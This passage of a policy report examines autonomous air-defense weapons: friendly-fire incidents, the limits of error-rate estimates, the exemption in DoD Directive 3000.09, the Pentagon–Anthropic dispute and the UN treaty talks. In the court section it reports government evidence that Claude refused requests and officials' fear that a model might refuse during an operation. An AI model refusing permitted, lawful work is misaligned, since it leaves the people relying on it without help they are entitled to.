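Automation can also prevent a shot without taking decision time from the crew or slowing other shots. The lock that Eyer describes stops the ship from firing at an aircraft that sends a valid friendly reply. It does not protect an aircraft whose transponder has failed or whose reply gets stuck in the ship's software, so crews need to know when identification equipment is broken. The Tornado crew did not know that their transponder was silent, and the Gettysburg's watch crew did not know that the ship's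 IFF was failing.

Both faults could have been found before anyone had to decide quickly. After the Tornado was lost, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every crew test its aircraft's IFF with a controller after takeoff, and that engineers make the cockpit warning work for every kind of failure. These checks would take a defender seconds during a quiet part of the flight rather than during an attack.

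### Why the cases do not give an error rate

The documented cases do not divide neatly into human mistakes and machine mistakes. The Tornado and Gettysburg shots each combined a human decision with faulty information from a machine. In the Kuwait case a pilot apparently fired, but what information he had is not public. None of the four is a confirmed case of a weapon choosing and firing on a friendly aircraft without a person's decision. That may be because automatic firing is safe, or only because armies seldom use it when friendly aircraft are nearby.

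Calculating an error rate also requires a count of correct decisions. Militaries investigate when a crew shoots down a friendly jet, but they do not normally publish how many times crews recognized one and held their fire. For ships, a useful rate would be based on how often friendly aircraft flew within range of a ship that was ready to fire. The number of attacks does not measure this, although it is reported. According to Air Force Times, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times by the time of the Gettysburg's mistake.

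Near misses are just as hard to count. The Gettysburg tracked a third friendly jet without firing, which became public only because another shot had prompted an investigation. The Kuwait case could count as three mistakes or as one pilot's misunderstanding, and counting it as three would triple the rate.

Even complete counts would leave a lot of uncertainty when the numbers are this small. Suppose crews made one mistake in 1,000 comparable decisions and an automatic system made two in another 1,000. With standard 95% ranges, the true average could be about 0.03 to 5.6 mistakes per 1,000 for the crews and about 0.2 to 7.2 for the system. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so the system might be safer than the crews.

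Crews and software would also have to face comparable decisions. Armies are more likely to use automatic modes against ballistic missiles, which fly much faster than any friendly aircraft, and to leave doubtful tracks to people. If they do, crews would make more mistakes than software simply because they get the harder cases. A fair test would give both the same recorded tracks, including friendly aircraft with broken transponders, and the same time to decide.

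## Rules on firing without human approval

U.S. military rules already allow a weapon to fire at incoming drones without a person approving each target. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a person to authorize the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that he was wrong.

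The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023). Designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a commander can exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to switch the weapon on. War on the Rocks notes that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

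### The exemption for saturation attacks

Most autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval from senior officials, one before formal development and one before the military fields them. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The undersecretary for research joins them in the first round, and the undersecretary for acquisition joins them in the second.

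A weapon can skip both rounds of review if it is meant to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks" on a base, vehicle, ship or aircraft with people in it. The defense must be local, an operator must supervise the weapon, and the targets must be equipment. The Phalanx gun meets these conditions.

The exemption therefore makes it quicker to develop and field such a weapon. When a crew may use automatic mode still depends on commanders and their rules of engagement. A weapon outside the exemption may also fire without human approval if the senior officials accept it.

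The Department of Defense wrote a narrower exemption in 2012:

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Anything except people | Materiel |
| Bases with people | Static defense | Static defense, including by networked weapons located elsewhere |
| Vehicles and ships with people aboard | Weapons on board | Weapons on board or networked |
| Remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and ships | Not included | Included, even if the attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack |

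The change to "materiel" may be less strict in practice than it looks. A helicopter is materiel in the ordinary sense of the word, and the exemption does not require the equipment to be unoccupied. Both versions also exempt non-lethal jammers that affect only equipment, even without an operator's supervision.

### What still applies

A weapon exempt from senior approval must still pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It must finish each engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or prompt the operator for input. Operators need training, a display they can understand and a clear way to turn the weapon's functions on and off. Lawyers must review the weapon before the military buys it, and officials must document why it qualifies for the exemption. A commander would need senior approval to attack enemy vehicles with a base's exempt automatic gun.

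The testing requirement is demanding if taken seriously. The directive's list of causes of failure, which Human Rights Watch also quotes, includes jamming, false signals, decoys and situations nobody anticipated. Ukraine faces most of these on an ordinary night, so a test with a few identical drones in a clear sky would not be enough.

The Pentagon may not apply its safeguards consistently. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The survey covered only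 ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, and the guidelines come from a 2021 memo rather than Directive 3000.09. But the exemption also relies on testing and monitoring to replace the senior review.

The Pentagon has also been speeding up the approvals that remain. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 under which lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of getting the necessary information. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo does not change the rules on operational use. It could get weapons to a base like Tower 22 sooner, but it won't reduce the seconds a crew spends deciding whether to fire.

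### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) describes an order that calls for faster adoption of AI but also for systems that respect the chain of command.

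The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, may indicate where the update is heading. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes its description of future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, while acknowledging serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The Phalanx gun does both in automatic mode, so the statement can be true only if the official did not count the gun's older software as AI.

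Congress may add its own rules. Senator Mark Kelly put a provision in the annual defense bill to keep people in authority over the lethal use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The effect on drone defense would depend on how the rules define lethal use of force, because shooting down a drone with nobody aboard may not count.

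### Michael's two scenarios

Saturation attacks also came up in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic and three competitors contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later insisted that the companies allow all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the company argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for such weapons and would endanger both soldiers and civilians.

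Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, objected to a company setting policies beyond what Congress had passed. He said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* that the department already had many regulations on autonomy, including on what a base could do about a drone swarm if humans could not react fast enough. He was right that the rules address this, since Directive 3000.09 has an exemption for such attacks.

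SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes a March 2026 podcast in which Michael gave more detail, using two scenarios. In the first, a laser autonomously shoots down drones to protect a base full of sleeping soldiers, and Michael asked who could oppose that. In the second, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. An operator might not be able to tell by eye what to hit, and Michael thought an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would happen in space.

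Automatic fire is easier to justify in the missile scenario. A 15-second approval would take a sixth of the 90 seconds, and the interceptor needs much of the rest to reach its target. Few friendly objects fly like a hypersonic missile, so commanders could safely approve firing on that class of target before an attack, and that approval would still be a human decision.

In the drone scenario, defenders often have more time, but there are also more things they could mistake for the target. At Tower 22, another base where soldiers were asleep, an autonomous laser would have had to distinguish the attacking drone from an American one that was landing. That is a good reason to ask how it would distinguish them before agreeing with Michael.

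Neither scenario needs a model like Claude to aim or fire the weapon. Claude is a general-purpose model that works mainly with language. Harris and Cho list its reported military uses as intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. A laser or interceptor needs software that processes sensor data many times a second. The Phalanx has had such software since 1980, and Ukraine's interceptor drones use small programs trained to recognize a Shahed. A general-purpose model might help officers plan a defense or help engineers write the targeting software.

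Michael was also considering future swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles that might use more capable models. Anthropic's claim about reliability matters more for those weapons, but it is about current models and could become outdated.

### What Anthropic offered and how the courts ruled

Both sides' accounts suggest that Anthropic was willing to make exceptions for defense. Michael said in the podcast that the company offered one for the missile and another for the drone swarm. According to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), an Anthropic spokesman said every draft of the contract would have allowed "missile defense and similar uses". The two sides disagree about a December 2025 conversation. People familiar with the administration say Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the missile question by suggesting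 that officials check with the company during the attack. The spokesman called this "patently false".

Michael rejected the exceptions because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. That is a reasonable concern for a military that would have to renegotiate whenever a new weapon appeared. Anthropic's published usage policy, which banned using the model to design weapons, was also broad enough to worry a buyer. But an exception for missile defense does not show whether the model could have fired without human approval, and the two sides have not published the drafts. The dispute was therefore mostly about who sets the limits on future uses, and it provides little evidence about whether a base needs autonomous weapons to survive a drone attack.

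On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could let an adversary sabotage national security systems. He did so under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each decision in a separate court.

In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on the first designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law requires a bad motive, while the appeals court read the second as requiring only a reasonable concern about risk.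 The dissenting judge thought both laws required malicious intent.

The government's evidence included cases in which Claude had refused requests, and officials worried that people could die if it refused during an operation. Anthropic later resolved those cases, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government argued that the model might fail to act and Anthropic that such models might act wrongly, and either fault would be a reason not to let one control a gun that has seconds to respond.

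The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favored the government since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its systems. It has agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies to use their models on classified networks.

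### The UN talks and the Red Cross

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots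 said the result had been weakened.

The draft had already lost some of its strictest provisions. In September, UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing The Washington Post, reported that American and Russian delegates had secured the removal of a requirement that a person verify a target chosen by AI before a strike. The words "predictably" and "reliably" were also removed. The American objection to those words is odd, because the Department of Defense requires its own autonomous weapons to function as anticipated and lists reliability among its AI principles.

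If the verification requirement had covered every target, it could have prohibited automatic fire at drones as well as at people, depending largely on whether a commander could verify a class of targets in advance. A treaty could avoid this problem by limiting the requirement to weapons that may hit people.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A gun that fires only at drones and missiles would be restricted rather than prohibited if its behavior was predictable. Software that uses preset rules about speed, height and direction is easier to predict than image-recognition software applied to an unfamiliar type of drone. But predictable software can still make mistakes. The software that misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile in 2003 also used preset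 criteria.

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic object to the whole American directive, arguing that it could make autonomous weapons easier to develop instead of adequately controlling them. The exemption supports their point because it removes two senior reviews. For weapons that fire at equipment, though, those reviews may matter less than good testing.

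### Limits that would confine an exception to defense

The simplest limit would allow automatic fire only at targets with nobody aboard. Sensors usually can't detect whether an aircraft has a crew, so uncrewed targets have to be identified by speed, height, shape and radio replies. This works well for ballistic missiles, which leave little time for human approval. It works badly for Shahed-type drones because they are as slow as helicopters, though their low speed also gives people time to decide. The limit does not protect people below from debris.

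Restricting the weapon to a fixed place would also help, because commanders could keep friendly aircraft out of a known zone and learn who lives under it. How much it helps depends on the size of the zone. A gun with a range of 2 km covers about 13 square kilometers, while an interceptor drone that can fly 30 km from its launcher covers about 2,800. Both could count as defending the same base, particularly since the 2023 exemption includes weapons located elsewhere. A useful rule would limit the area over which the weapon may fire as well as the place it protects.

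The value of a time limit can be estimated from

friendly aircraft at risk = friendly flights per hour × hours in automatic mode × chance of a wrong label

Suppose two friendly aircraft an hour pass within range and the software labels 5% of them hostile. On average, automatic mode would put one aircraft at risk in every 60 ten-minute periods, compared with 2.4 in a full day. The short period is much safer, but someone has to recognize the attack in time to turn on automatic mode, which the crew of the USS Stark did not do in 1987. Russia has also stretched attacks on Ukraine over a night and the following day, so even a rule that allows automatic fire only during an attack could permit it for 24 hours.

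The fourth safeguard is a person who can stop the weapon, which Directive 3000.09 requires for the exemption. In a burst, that person can halt all fire to protect a known friendly aircraft but has no time to check most targets. Halting fire also depends on a working link to the weapon. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive had a useful rule that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles had to be designed not to choose new targets after losing contact. A similar rule for networked defenses would protect friendly aircraft but would also let an enemy stop the weapon from firing by jamming the link.

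The limits work best together. A gun beside a runway would be fairly safe if it fired for only ten minutes, only at objects diving faster than any friendly aircraft, and with a controller ready to stop it. A network of interceptors that attacks slow drones over a whole province all winter would also be "defensive", but none of the limits would restrict it much.

### Whether exceptions spread

Critics of defensive exceptions worry that they will spread to other uses. The American exemption grew between 2012 and 2023, which supports this worry. The drone analyst Zak Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that adding unmanned vehicles to the exemption made it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, a four-legged robot. A robot that accompanies an attack can fire at enemy equipment "in defense" of itself, so the word does little to separate defensive from offensive use. According to Just Security,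 some weapons can also already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, which a new order could change overnight.

Supporters of an exemption can point to the Phalanx gun. American ships have carried it for more than 45 years, yet the US Army kept a person in the process for the land version. A military can evidently automate one kind of defense without automating the next. Removing the exemption would slow down guns that protect sailors, and senior officials could still approve other autonomous weapons directly.

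The Phalanx's record is reassuring about short-range guns on ships, but less so about newer weapons. An interceptor drone flies much farther, and its software can be retrained for other targets or, like SkyFall's, may already lock onto people. The Red Cross's rules based on a weapon's target would handle this risk better than an exception for "defense", since a weapon switched from targeting drones to targeting people would become illegal even if its owner still called it defensive. Physical limits, such as stops that keep a gun from pointing at the ground, would also help because they are harder for an enemy or an impatient commander to change than a policy.
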